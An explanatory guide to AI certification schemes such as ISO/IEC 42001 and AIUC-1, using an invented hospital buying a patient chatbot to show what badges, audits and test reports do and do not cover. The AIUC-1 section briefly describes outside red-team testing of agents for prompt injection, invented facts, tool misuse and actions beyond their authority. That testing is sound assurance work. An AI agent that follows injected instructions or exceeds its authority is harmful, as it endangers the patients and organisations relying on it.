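# AI safety certificates and assurance labels: what they cover, and how competing schemes could be governed

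## What is an AI certificate, and who stands behind it?

An AI certificate is a written statement by an independent body that an AI company, or something the company makes or does, meets a stated set of requirements. Buyers usually see only a label, such as a badge or seal on a web page or in a tender, which stands for a certificate or for some looser kind of assurance. Aviation, food safety and medical devices had such certificates long before AI did. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), reports that, according to experts in such fields, principles, standards and methods of checking had to develop first, and certification was consistently among the last pieces to mature. Many AI standards were still in draft when it was published. AI vendors nonetheless now display labels from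 many schemes, and these labels cover very different things.

Aldermoor, an invented hospital, wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about visiting hours, how to prepare for a scan, and whether to keep taking a tablet before surgery. One vendor on its shortlist, Pennick, shows three badges on the first page of its brochure. The first reads "ISO/IEC 42001 certified", which refers to a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The second reads "AIUC-1 certified", which refers to a privately run scheme for AI agents. The third reads "Independently safety tested" and names a laboratory. Pennick also quotes a score of 94 per cent on a benchmark of medical questions and says the chatbot follows its own responsible-AI principles. Its competitors show one badge each, or none. The hospital's buyer has to work out whether any of this makes Pennick's chatbot the safer choice.

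### Standards, schemes and the bodies that run them

A standard is a published document of requirements or guidance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes many of them, often jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO issues no certificates and lets nobody use its logo in connection with certification, so a vendor's certificate to an ISO standard always comes from another organization. Some standards are unsuitable for certification. ISO 26000, on social responsibility, is guidance, and ANSI (2010), the US standards institute, published a warning that any certificate to it would be a misuse.

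A certification scheme turns requirements into a check that a vendor can pass or fail. ISO/IEC 17000, the field's standard vocabulary, defines a scheme as rules that describe the thing to check (the object of assessment), set the requirements it has to meet, and provide the method of checking (ISO, 2020). The scheme owner is the person or organisation that develops and maintains these rules. Owners can be governments, trade associations, private companies, or certification bodies, which then apply rules they wrote themselves.

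The scheme owner has to decide how strictly to specify the method. In its draft revision of ISO/IEC 17067, a guide for scheme designers, ISO (2025) warns that general rules leave the choice of checks to each certification body. Two certificates under one scheme may then rest on quite different work. Very detailed rules give consistent results, but they fit fewer cases and can delay improvements. That trade-off is difficult for AI because products change faster than committees rewrite test methods.

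The certification body carries out its checks in a fixed order. Its staff plan the job, choose samples, and gather evidence by audit, test or inspection. Someone then reviews whether the evidence is adequate and decides whether the object meets the requirements. The body issues a certificate only after that decision. Many schemes add surveillance, which means repeat checks that keep the certificate valid. A mark is a logo that a certified vendor may use under licence. ISO recommends a legally enforceable agreement to control its use, including what the vendor must do once the certificate lapses. The certificate is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee, so if Pennick's chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the badges alone give the hospital no claim against anyone.

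Accreditation is one level above certification. It is formal recognition that a certification body or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in specific kinds of checking, and it normally comes from a national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service.

### Following one badge back

Suppose the buyer starts with the ISO/IEC 42001 badge. The logo usually names the certification body; if it doesn't, Pennick should be able to supply the name. The buyer then asks for the certificate, which lists what the badge leaves out: the legal entity that holds it, the sites and activities it covers, the edition of the standard, and the dates. The certificate may be narrower than the badge suggested. It might belong to Pennick's parent company, or cover an office that builds a different product.

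The next step is to find out who accredited the certification body, and for what. Accreditation covers specific activities, so a body accredited to audit quality management may not be accredited to audit AI management. The quickest way to check is IAF CertSearch, a global database where anyone can look up a certificate and the status of the body that issued it. According to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*, the database holds only accredited certificates. An empty search result could therefore mean that the claim is false or that the certification body never sought accreditation.

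A certification body can legitimately operate without accreditation. ISO leaves that choice to the body and tells buyers that an unaccredited body is not necessarily disreputable. But the buyer then has no outside confirmation of the body's competence and has to judge it unaided. If a vendor does write "accredited", it is worth asking by whom, because ISO's definition allows an accreditation body to get its authority from government, contracts, market acceptance or the owner of a scheme. A private scheme whose owner approves its own auditors can therefore use the same word as a scheme under a national accreditation body.

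Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), a not-for-profit society under New Zealand law, sits above the national bodies. On 1 January 2026 it took over the work of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). It runs an arrangement under which accreditation bodies recognise one another's programmes as equivalent, so that a certificate issued in one country counts in another (Global ACI, 2026). According to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026), IAF and ILAC marks stay valid during the transition, so buyers may see either the old or the new marks on certificates for some time. Confidence in the accreditation bodies themselves comes from peer evaluation against another standard, ISO/IEC 17011, so the chain ends with bodies that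 evaluate one another.

Each organisation in the chain vouches only for the one below it. The accreditation body's assessors examine how the certification body works but do not audit Pennick themselves. The certification body's auditors examined Pennick's management system and may never have asked the chatbot a question. An unbroken chain gives the hospital good reason to believe that a competent body checked the thing named on the certificate, but it does not establish that this is the thing the hospital cares about.

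### Statements that resemble certificates

Pennick's brochure also contains statements that look like certification and are something else. ISO sorts checks by who performs them. The first party is the provider of the object, the second party is somebody with an interest in using it, and the third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. Certification is a statement by a third party. (Independence here means freedom from the vendor's control. It does not rule out the ordinary commercial arrangement in which the vendor pays the certification body's fee.)

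Pennick's affirmation that it follows its own principles is a first-party statement, called a declaration. It would still be a declaration if Pennick hired an outside consultant to do the checking under its control. A declaration can be backed by solid testing, but it lacks an independent decision on the result. If the hospital ran a trial with its own nurses, that would be a second-party check, and ISO has no special name for the resulting statement.

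The laboratory badge refers to a test report. Testing, in ISO's sense, means determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. The results hold only for the items tested, and the laboratory may report them without judging whether they are good enough. A chatbot that did badly in the tests could therefore truthfully be called "independently safety tested". A certificate can extend to the whole object, because somebody has reviewed the samples and decided that they suffice.

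Audit opinions come from accounting. For ISO, an audit is a way of gathering and weighing evidence, and the decision to certify comes later, whereas accountants treat the signed opinion as the end product. The opinion is part of a report that describes what the auditor examined and the date or period covered. The auditor can qualify the opinion, which means accepting the controls in general while naming exceptions. The SOC 2 reports that software vendors give customers about their security controls contain this kind of opinion. A badge marked "audited" omits any exceptions, so the buyer needs the report.

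A benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of questions that a model got right, is even weaker evidence of conformity. The 94 per cent can show conformity only if someone has set in advance what score is required and for what use. Vendors very often run the benchmark themselves. The score may still be informative about the model's medical knowledge, perhaps more so than any of the badges.

### What can be checked, and which standard binds the checker

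ISO and IEC publish a separate standard for each kind of object, addressed to the body that does the checking rather than to the vendor. The current standard for bodies that certify management systems dates from 2015, and IEC (2015) describes it as a set of principles and requirements for competence, consistency and impartiality. The other standards have much the same aims. Those for inspection and for certifying people have newer editions, which ANAB, a US accreditation body, announced in *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026).

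| Object of assessment | Example from the hospital's case | Standard for the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | How Pennick runs its AI work | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| Product, process or service | The chatbot | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Person | An AI auditor's competence | ISO/IEC 17024 |
| Items under test | One version's answers to a set of prompts | ISO/IEC 17025 (laboratories) |
| Items under inspection | The chatbot's set-up at the hospital | ISO/IEC 17020 |
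| Claim | Pennick's published error rate | ISO/IEC 17029 |
| Certification body or laboratory | The firm that tested the chatbot | ISO/IEC 17011 (accreditation bodies) |

ISO/IEC 17067 is not in the table because it gives only recommendations for designing schemes. It sets no requirements, so a certification body cannot be accredited to it. The 2013 edition covers product certification. A revision would extend it to schemes of every kind, but in June 2026 ISO still listed that revision as a final draft awaiting approval.

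The guide is still useful to a buyer because it sorts product schemes by how much checking follows the first certificate. In type 1a, the certification body examines one or more samples, issues a certificate for that type of product and does no surveillance. The certificate does not cover items made afterwards. In type 5, the body continues checking after certification, and can take samples from the factory or the market, assess production and audit the management system. Type 6 applies the same idea to services and processes, with periodic audits. These categories were developed around manufactured goods and fit software imperfectly. If Pennick updates its chatbot every month, somebody has to decide whether each update is another copy of the certified product or a new product. ISO leaves this to the scheme, whose rules should state how much an object can change before it needs a new assessment.

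Requirements for one kind of object do not carry over to another, even within a single scheme. ISO gives the example of an environmental scheme that covers both a company's environmental management system and the recycled content of its product. An independent body certifies the management system, while the recycled content rests on a declaration. If a logo showed only the scheme's name, a shopper could not tell which of the two it referred to. The hospital's buyer faces the same risk with any AI scheme that covers both a company and its products.

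### Models, systems and the five stages

"The chatbot" could mean either the model or the whole system. A model is the trained component, a very large set of numerical parameters that turns an input text into an output text. The system is what patients use. Pennick's might consist of a model licensed from another company, instructions that Pennick wrote for it, software that searches the hospital's leaflets for relevant passages, filters that block some answers, and a rule for passing urgent cases to a nurse. Two vendors can build systems on the same model that behave quite differently. A laboratory that tested only the model would not know whether the nurse rule works or whether the leaflets are out of date.

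Responsibility is split along the same lines, but the divisions are unclear. *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), by the Certification Working Group, a panel of academics, auditors and AI firms, lists this among the gaps that could delay AI certification. The technology comes in complex layers from different suppliers, and the group found no well-developed scheme for settling who is responsible for each layer, or whom an auditor should ask to confirm a claim. If Pennick claims that the model it uses was not trained on patient records, only the model's developer can show the evidence, and Pennick's certification body may have no right to see it.

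An AI system's life has five stages, and in Pennick's case more than one organisation is at work in them:

- **Design and data.** People decide what the system is for and choose the data. Pennick defines the chatbot's tasks, while the model's developer chose the training text long before.
- **Training.** The developer adjusts the model's parameters on that data. Many vendors take no part in this stage.
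- **Evaluation.** Testers measure how the model or the finished system performs, usually before release.
- **Deployment.** The hospital connects the system to its website and its own documents and opens it to patients.
- **Operation and change.** Patients use it, staff monitor it, and Pennick or its supplier alters it, sometimes by swapping in a newer model.

A certificate can apply to one or several of these stages. The laboratory badge, for instance, applies to the evaluation stage and to the version the laboratory received.

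### The five facts a label must convey

To read a label correctly the hospital needs five facts about it.

1. **What was checked.** The answer should name the object: the company's management system, the model, the whole system in a particular version, or the firm that ran the tests. None of Pennick's three badges names its object outright, although a buyer who knows ISO/IEC 42001 can infer that the badge concerns how the company manages its AI work.
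2. **Against which requirements.** A document, its edition and, where there are levels or options, the ones that applied. The ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 badges name a document. "Safety tested" names no requirement at all, and the laboratory may have used its own list of prompts, or Pennick's.
3. **At which stage.** The hospital will use the chatbot in operation, with its own leaflets attached. It needs to know whether anyone looked at the system in that condition or only at an earlier one.
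4. **When.** The date of the check, the date on which the certificate expires, and whether surveillance takes place in between. For software the version matters as much as the date.
5. **By whom.** The name of the body that made the decision, its independence from the vendor, and the accreditation body behind it, if there is one. The laboratory badge gives a name, and the buyer can ask the national accreditation body whether that laboratory holds accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 for this kind of test.

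## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cover?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the way an organisation manages its AI work, within a boundary that the organisation draws for itself. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. It contains no test that an AI system has to pass. Manimbo (2026), in *Understanding ISO 42001*, writes that it neither regulates what AI systems produce nor prescribes technical methods. He leads the AI practice at Schellman, the certification body that audited Anthropic and AWS. The requirements concern responsibilities, risk assessments, records, and what staff do when something goes wrong. (EN 18286, a European standard for providers of high-risk systems, has a different purpose, tied to the EU AI Act.)

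Suppose that Pennick, the vendor in Aldermoor's tender, sells three AI products: the patient chatbot the hospital wants, a dictation tool called Pennick Notes that drafts clinic letters, and a scheduler that predicts which patients will miss appointments. Its largest customers have asked for a certificate for Notes, so Pennick seeks that certificate first.

### Building the management system

Pennick first works out its role. ISO/IEC 22989, the standard vocabulary for AI, distinguishes between AI producers, who develop systems, AI providers, who supply them, and AI users. One company can have all three roles. Pennick builds Notes and sells it, and its programmers may also use someone else's AI assistant to write code.

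The company then decides what the audit will cover. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, guidance from an accounting firm, recommends a statement that names the roles, systems, activities, departments and locations to be audited. Manimbo writes that organisations can scope their certification as they see fit, and Schellman reports that they generally choose customer-facing systems, because customers are usually the ones asking for the certificate. The scope can therefore depend more on sales demand than on risk. If no customer asks about Pennick's scheduler, it may be left out of the audit, even if it works badly for patients who have trouble getting to appointments.

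Pennick makes two assessments inside the boundary. The risk assessment lists what could go wrong with Notes, such as a wrong dose in a letter, and rates each risk against criteria Pennick sets itself for what is acceptable. The impact assessment covers the consequences for people, such as a patient whose doctor has an accent that the tool transcribes poorly.

The company then chooses controls, the measures that keep the risks acceptable. An annex to the standard lists reference controls, and the company can add others, such as a rule that a clinician signs every letter. According to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard does not mandate specific controls. It requires a statement of applicability, which records the controls the company applies and why it has left others out. If Pennick licenses its speech model, it might exclude the controls on acquiring training data because it trains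 nothing. An auditor can challenge a weak reason, but two companies with the same certificate can still run quite different controls, and only their statements of applicability would show it.

Finally, Pennick has to monitor whether the controls work, audit itself, report the results to its managers and correct what has failed. It repeats the assessments when the product, the data or the uses change. Manimbo stresses that the standard also treats bias as something to keep reviewing.

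### From the first audit to renewal

The certification body audits in two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read policies and other documents to judge whether the management system is well designed and ready for the full audit. This takes one or two days, according to *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Stage 2 typically takes one to three weeks, depending on the scope. The auditors interview staff, watch processes and collect evidence that the controls operate. They might pick one update to Notes and ask who approved it and on what evidence. The procedure does not require them to test Notes itself, for example by dictating a letter and checking the output.

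KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001* describes a three-year cycle, with a surveillance audit in each of the second and third years and then a recertification audit that starts a new cycle. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole management system again. LL-C's *Certificate* (2026) for the Danish company Auditdata gives 2 April 2026 as the auditors' last day on site, 9 April as the date of LL-C's decision, 9 April 2027 as the deadline for the first surveillance audit, and 8 April 2029 as the expiry date. The expiry date is therefore weak evidence that a company has been audited recently. Certificates can also change mid-cycle. LRQA's *Certificate of Approval* (2026) for ANS, an IT services company in Manchester, is dated 13 July 2026, although LRQA first approved ANS in September 2025 and the expiry date is still September 2028. A buyer with an older copy should ask for the current one.

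Companies also advertise the results of surveillance audits. Patil reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that the November 2025 audit of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, produced no findings. A finding here means that the company fell short of the standard's requirements, so the result concerns how AWS manages its AI work. It doesn't show how often the services themselves make errors.

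Auditors have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, which adds requirements specific to AI management systems to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links the specific competence criteria for auditors to the newness of this certification market. The contents list published by ISO/IEC (2025) includes sections on conflicts of interest, technical competence and how staff demonstrate it, outside experts, the scope of certification, the use of marks, and suspending a certificate or reducing its scope. A binding annex covers audit time, and another annex gives worked examples. Rules on audit time matter because a certification body that competes on price has an incentive to send fewer people for fewer days.

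The certificate template is in an informative, non-mandatory annex, so certification bodies can word their certificates differently. LRQA's certificate lists the activities at each of ANS's two sites and states the company's role in the standard's terms. LL-C's certificate gives a short description of activities and one address.

Several well-known certificates are older than this rulebook, so their first audits followed the general rules. AWS announced its certificate in November 2024, Google Cloud in December 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. Some national bodies granted accreditation later still. In a November 2025 release on ITWeb, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, BSI announced that it was the first body the United Kingdom Accreditation Service had accredited for this standard. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, dates that accreditation to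 January 2026.

### What the certificates name

The two certificates already mentioned show that what a certificate covers can be very different from what a customer buys. The scope of ANS's certificate begins with its "role as an AI User, of Third Party AI Tools", namely Microsoft's Copilot and Copilot Studio, and also includes hosting, support, consulting and training services. Auditdata's covers the use of AI to support software development and the running of its products, in consulting, and in internal processes. If Pennick's certificate used Auditdata's wording, it could be about programmers using a coding assistant, and the hospital would learn very little about the chatbot.

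The larger companies mostly describe the scope of their certificates on web pages. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* refers readers to the certificate for the list of services, though Patil names four. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* describes one certificate, and a separate Microsoft announcement describes another, issued by the certification body Mastermind. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in general terms. CMiC (2026), which sells software to construction firms, stated the scope in the first sentence of its press release. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) is a table of products against audit frameworks, which do not include ISO/IEC 42001.

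| Company | Products it names as covered | Where it directs buyers for the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract, Transcribe | AWS Artifact, in the customer's management console |
| Google Cloud | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace, the Gemini app | IAF CertSearch; potential customers can ask the sales team for more |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; separately, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | Service Trust Portal |
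| Anthropic | None in the announcement | Trust Center |
| CMiC | AL, a chatbot for analytics and reporting | No location in the press release |
| OpenAI | No ISO/IEC 42001 certificate listed | Not applicable |

Each of Google's three names covers several services. Google Cloud (2026) publishes a table showing which of well over a hundred services fall under its security certificates and audit reports, but the table has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer therefore cannot use it to check whether the AI certificate covers a particular service, such as Document AI. AWS's four names are more precise. For the full list of services certified under ISO standards, Patil refers readers to another page, AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified* (2026). That page names seven ISO standards at the top of the list, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them, so it would be wrong to assume that the AI certificate covers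 every service listed.

Anthropic's announcement refers to "our AI management system" and names no product. Its help page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among Anthropic's credentials, but that article applies only to commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API. A separate article covers the Free, Pro and Max plans. The list therefore doesn't establish whether the certificate covers the consumer products. A hospital whose staff use personal Pro accounts should not assume that the certificate covers those accounts without reading its wording.

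Sources conflict on whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. CEPA counts it among the companies that do. OpenAI's own table, updated on 28 July 2026, has columns only for security and privacy frameworks, and its *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO certifications. OpenAI doesn't deny holding the certificate on either page, but a company that held it would have every reason to list it, so a buyer should treat CEPA's claim as unconfirmed. The format of OpenAI's table is still the most useful of the six, because it ties each framework to named products. A customer had asked for this kind of detail in the forum thread *Trust Portal compliance certifications*, which asked whether every certification on the portal applied to the API.

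Certificates mostly omit the certified organisation's role in developing or supplying the AI. Microsoft includes Azure OpenAI models in the scope of its Azure certificate, but OpenAI trained those models. The certificate covers Microsoft's management system, so it is evidence of how Microsoft selects, hosts and monitors the models, but little evidence of how OpenAI trained them. Customers also have their own responsibilities. Microsoft tells customers who want certification that an assessor must examine their organisation and their implementation of Copilot, and AWS tells its customers that its certification does not make them certified.

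CMiC gives the clearest scope, which is the design, development, deployment and operation of AL. AL is one small component of NEXUS, the platform promoted in the press release, which runs a construction firm's finances and projects. ForConstructionPros' *CMiC Launches NEXUS, an AI-Powered ERP Platform for the Construction Industry* describes NEXUS as built on more than 25 AI agents. The press release's headline nonetheless links the certificate to the "rigor" behind the whole platform. Eight days after the release, CMiC announced further agents for job costing. Under the wording of 1 September, the certificate does not cover these agents unless CMiC has since had it extended.

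### Whether a buyer can read the scope

A buyer can usually confirm that one of these six companies has a certificate well before finding out what is in it, because none of them prints the full certificate on the pages that announce or describe it. AWS customers have to log in to a console to see theirs, and a hospital still choosing a supplier may not have access. Anthropic announced that its certificate is on its Trust Center, while its help page directs readers to request copies of compliance documents there. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), a public registry entry, includes a date and a description of the standard but no scope wording.

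Companies face no technical or legal obstacle to publishing the complete certificate, since ANS and Auditdata both do so online. Certification bodies could also publish the missing details. BSI's public directory lists the scope of a client's certificate next to its dates, as in the entry for Microsoft Limited's information-security certificate. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* lets anyone search by company, certificate number or standard, so readers could at least check whether the certificates of Anthropic, AWS and CMiC are still valid.

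The statement of applicability is even harder to obtain. LRQA's certificate for ANS cites version 8.0 of the statement and LL-C's certificate for Auditdata cites version 02, but neither reproduces it. Without the statement, a buyer knows the certified scope and the standard but not which controls the company left out.

### Three products, one certificate

Pennick passes its audit and receives a certificate covering "the AI management system governing the design, development and support of Pennick Notes" at its Leeds office. The certificate does not cover Pennick's chatbot or scheduler. The marketing department then drafts some sentences about the certificate for the company brochure.

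| Draft sentence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification for the AI management system behind Pennick Notes." | True | It gives the object and the product in scope. |
| "Pennick is ISO/IEC 42001 certified." | True, easily misread | Readers may assume that all three products are in scope. |
| "An accredited body has audited how we manage AI." | True, easily misread | The audit concerned the work on Notes only. |
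| "Certified AI management, from the makers of the Pennick chatbot." | True, easily misread | Each half is accurate, but the chatbot is outside the scope. |
| "Pennick Notes is ISO/IEC 42001 certified." | False | The certificate is for a management system, and no product can hold it. |
| "We build all our AI under a certified management system." | False | Two of the three products are outside it. |
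| "ISO has certified our AI." | False | ISO certifies nobody, and the AI is not the object. |
| "Auditors have confirmed that Notes is accurate." | False | The standard sets no level of accuracy to confirm. |
| "Our certificate covers every hospital that uses Notes." | False | Each hospital's own use needs its own assessment. |

Real companies come closest to writing the fifth sentence. CMiC's release describes the certificate correctly at the start, but later refers to "CMiC's certified AI chatbot". Manfra (2024), in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, wrote that the certificate gives customers assurance that "our AI services meet the industry standards for quality, safety, and ethical considerations". An audit of management cannot support that claim about services. Certification bodies try to prevent such claims. LL-C prints on Auditdata's certificate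 that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Vendors can state this limit too. Anaplan, a software company with the certificate, says in *AI governance you can verify* that the standard does not certify any single product or model.

Sentences of the second kind are harder to police because each is accurate. Aldermoor can protect itself by asking for the scope statement and looking for the word "chatbot". It should ask again at renewal. Any feature Pennick adds to Notes falls within the existing scope, and the auditors may examine it at their next visit. Before the certificate can cover the chatbot, the certification body has to agree to widen the scope.

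### Whether good management shows in the product

Even if Pennick extended the certificate to the chatbot, Aldermoor would still not know how often the chatbot gives wrong advice about tablets. Pennick might decide that one wrong answer in 200 is acceptable, record its reasons, measure the rate every month and act whenever the rate exceeds that level. A competitor might choose one in 5,000. Both could pass, because the auditors check whether each company has sensible criteria and follows them, and the number would not appear on either certificate. Anaplan lists mathematical accuracy among the things the standard evaluates, which is right only in this indirect sense.

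Certification bodies acknowledge most of these limits. ERM CVS's *ISO 42001 Certification* tells prospective clients that the certificate does not guarantee specific AI performance outcomes, but shows that the company actively assesses and controls risks such as bias and has a process for responding when AI behaves unacceptably. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2026), issued for a different standard, ISO 9001 on quality management, disclaims any assurance about the certified organisation's performance, citing the limits of an audit based on samples. CEPA similarly notes that an ISO 42001 certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude.

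Manimbo replies that the standard addresses organisational weaknesses that cause many AI failures, such as unclear accountability, poor data governance or a lack of monitoring after release. The argument is stronger for products that change often. If a laboratory tests Pennick's chatbot in January and Pennick updates it every month, by spring the laboratory's report describes a version that patients no longer use. An auditor cannot test future versions, but can check whether Pennick has a working procedure for testing them and whether somebody has the authority to stop a release. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that standards gave his company a structure for managing AI risks, while rigid laws struggled to keep up.

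The reply has merit, because a company with no such procedures will eventually ship a bad update without noticing. But it gives less reason to trust any particular certified company. Manimbo's firm sells these audits, and neither he nor CEPA cites a comparison of failures at certified and uncertified companies. The reply also depends on yearly visits being enough to keep companies following their procedures, yet a vendor that updates monthly makes about a dozen changes between visits, and the auditors will see only a sample of them. Most importantly, a well-run process makes a product meet the company's own standard, which may be too low.

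The certificate's practical value to Aldermoor is the paperwork behind it. If the chatbot is in scope, Pennick must have an impact assessment for it, criteria for acceptable risk and records of monitoring. The hospital can ask to see these and compare Pennick's figure for acceptable wrong answers with what its own pharmacists would tolerate. If Pennick cannot produce a figure, the certificate should count for very little in the tender.

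## What do certificates for AI products, agents and testing firms cover?

These certificates cover something narrower than how a company manages its AI work. Depending on the scheme, assessors examine one AI agent, one finished application, the risks of one product, how a company builds its systems, or the competence of a firm that tests other companies' systems. Some schemes, including the one behind Pennick's second badge, "AIUC-1 certified", send testers to question the chatbot itself, which an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does not have to do.

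### AIUC-1 and its six domains

An AI agent is a system that can take actions as well as write text. Pennick's chatbot would clearly be one if it could move a patient's appointment in Aldermoor's booking system. AIUC-1 is a set of requirements for agents, owned by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reports that AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compares AIUC-1 to the SOC 2 reports that start-ups use to win over large customers.

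Published descriptions of AIUC-1 give different figures for its size. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cites more than 50 controls, LRQA cites thousands of simulated attacks every quarter, and Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) cites more than 5,000 test scenarios. The edition of 15 July 2026 is the better guide. AIUC attached it to its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. It has 53 numbered entries, but AIUC has merged two of them into others, leaving 51 requirements in force. It gives no number of test scenarios. The figure of 5,000 may describe AIUC's test library correctly, but no requirement depends on it, and Mindgard adds that it includes many variants of the same attack. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so a buyer should ask which edition a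 certificate refers to.

| Domain | Requirements in force | What they deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | How the company uses customers' data; leaks of personal data, secrets or another customer's records |
| Security | 10 | Attacks on the agent, access rights, actions beyond the agent's authority |
| Safety | 12 | Harmful, biased or off-topic answers; testing before release |
| Reliability | 4 | Invented facts and unsafe use of other software |
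| Accountability | 15 | Plans for failures, approval of changes, checks on suppliers, logs, telling users that they are talking to an AI |
| Society | 2 | Misuse for cyber attacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |

Under each requirement, the text lists controls that a company should have and others that it may have. The requirement to prevent invented facts, for example, recommends citations for factual claims and makes displays of confidence optional. Some whole requirements are optional too. The submission describes at least five, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review. Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, lists weak escalation controls among the common risks in customer service on its *AIUC-1 Certification* page. Yet Pennick could apparently hold the certificate for a chatbot that never passes an urgent case to a nurse, provided it met the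 mandatory requirements. Aldermoor would have to ask which optional requirements Pennick chose.

Six requirements in AIUC-1 call for tests by outside experts at least every three months. The testers try to manipulate the agent with hostile inputs, including prompt injection (instructions slipped into text the agent reads). They also test for harmful answers, off-topic answers, risks specific to the customer, invented facts, and misuse of the software tools the agent can operate. The company has to record the results and track the repairs. AIUC-1 sets no maximum error rate, so, as with ISO/IEC 42001, the certificate alone does not show how often the agent gives wrong answers. The advantage of AIUC-1 is that outside testers have measured the rate, and the buyer can ask for it and for the acceptance criteria they applied.

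The evidence is much thinner in some domains than in others. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy requirements under Safety and Society. He is right about Society, where the main evidence is test results from the developer of the underlying model. Safety is more mixed, since three of its twelve requirements call for outside tests.

One requirement, that companies prevent out-of-scope outputs, depends heavily on the agent's purpose. Healthcare advice is given as an example of such an output. That example suits an agent that sells phone contracts, but Aldermoor wants a chatbot that tells patients whether to keep taking a tablet before surgery. The testers would need to know which medical questions it may answer and which it must refuse. They would work from a risk taxonomy, a list of risks graded by severity, which Pennick writes itself.

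### From the first audit to the quarterly tests

*AIUC-1 Certification Services*, by the auditing firm Sensiba, describes the first audit. Sensiba and the vendor agree on which agent to assess, then review its architecture. The auditors collect evidence on legal, technical and operational controls, such as data-handling procedures and monitoring, and the vendor fills the gaps they find. Next, testers attack the agent and check it for invented facts and unsafe tool use, and the vendor fixes the weaknesses. Sensiba then sends its audit report to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

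The certificate therefore describes the agent after repairs. That is normal in certification and does patients no harm. But a vendor whose agent failed most of its tests at first gets the same badge as one whose agent passed them all, and only the test results would show the difference.

Sources disagree on who runs the tests. Mindgard, which sells software for testing AI systems, says the auditor does. AIUC states in its submission that it conducts the recurring technical evaluations itself, while outside auditors assess the controls. AIUC should know its own procedure, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* fits its account by describing BSI's part as the "Operational Controls Audit". The difference matters to a buyer because an audit report with BSI's name on it means that BSI examined Pennick's policies and controls, while AIUC tried to make the chatbot give dangerous advice.

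According to Mindgard, the certificate is valid for twelve months, and the agent must go through technical tests at least every three months to keep it. The audit of controls is annual. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only that audit and advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test. Mindgard reports that AIUC has published no procedure for a failed quarterly test, such as a repair deadline or grace period. Until it does, Aldermoor cannot assume that a badge will be removed from a website when an agent fails, and it would do well to include a duty to report failures in its contract.

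### The vendor picks the agent and the version

AIUC-1 applies to agents, but Zeltser notes that it does not define "AI agent". The vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools, data and settings belong to it. Pennick could submit a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, with booking switched off and no medicines leaflets attached. If it passed, the badge would be accurate, but Aldermoor would learn very little from it about the chatbot it plans to buy.

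AIUC recognises this problem in its FSB submission, which proposes definitions of an agent and of the wider system around it. It recommends that assessment records state the configuration, the edition of the criteria, the date and extent of testing, and any open findings. It also lists changes that should prompt another review, including new models, instructions, data sources, tools and customer groups. The proposals cover how banks and their regulators should treat assurance in general, but a buyer can use them as a template and ask Pennick to fill it in for its AIUC-1 certificate.

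AIUC-1 requires the vendor to decide which changes need formal approval, including the choice of model, and to test those changes internally before release. If Pennick swaps in a new model the week after a quarterly test, only Pennick has to check the new version until the next test.

The submission also warns that a provider's certificates do not by themselves show that a customer has set up a particular use properly. In Aldermoor's case, the testers would not have seen the hospital's own leaflets or its connection to the booking system unless Pennick had included them.

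### One company in five roles

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, thinks AIUC's incentives raise the most serious question about its scheme. AIUC wrote the requirements, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents it certifies. For ISO/IEC 42001, different organisations write the standard, audit against it and accredit the auditors. Zack Korman, a security researcher whom Zeltser cites, argues that AIUC's arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step.

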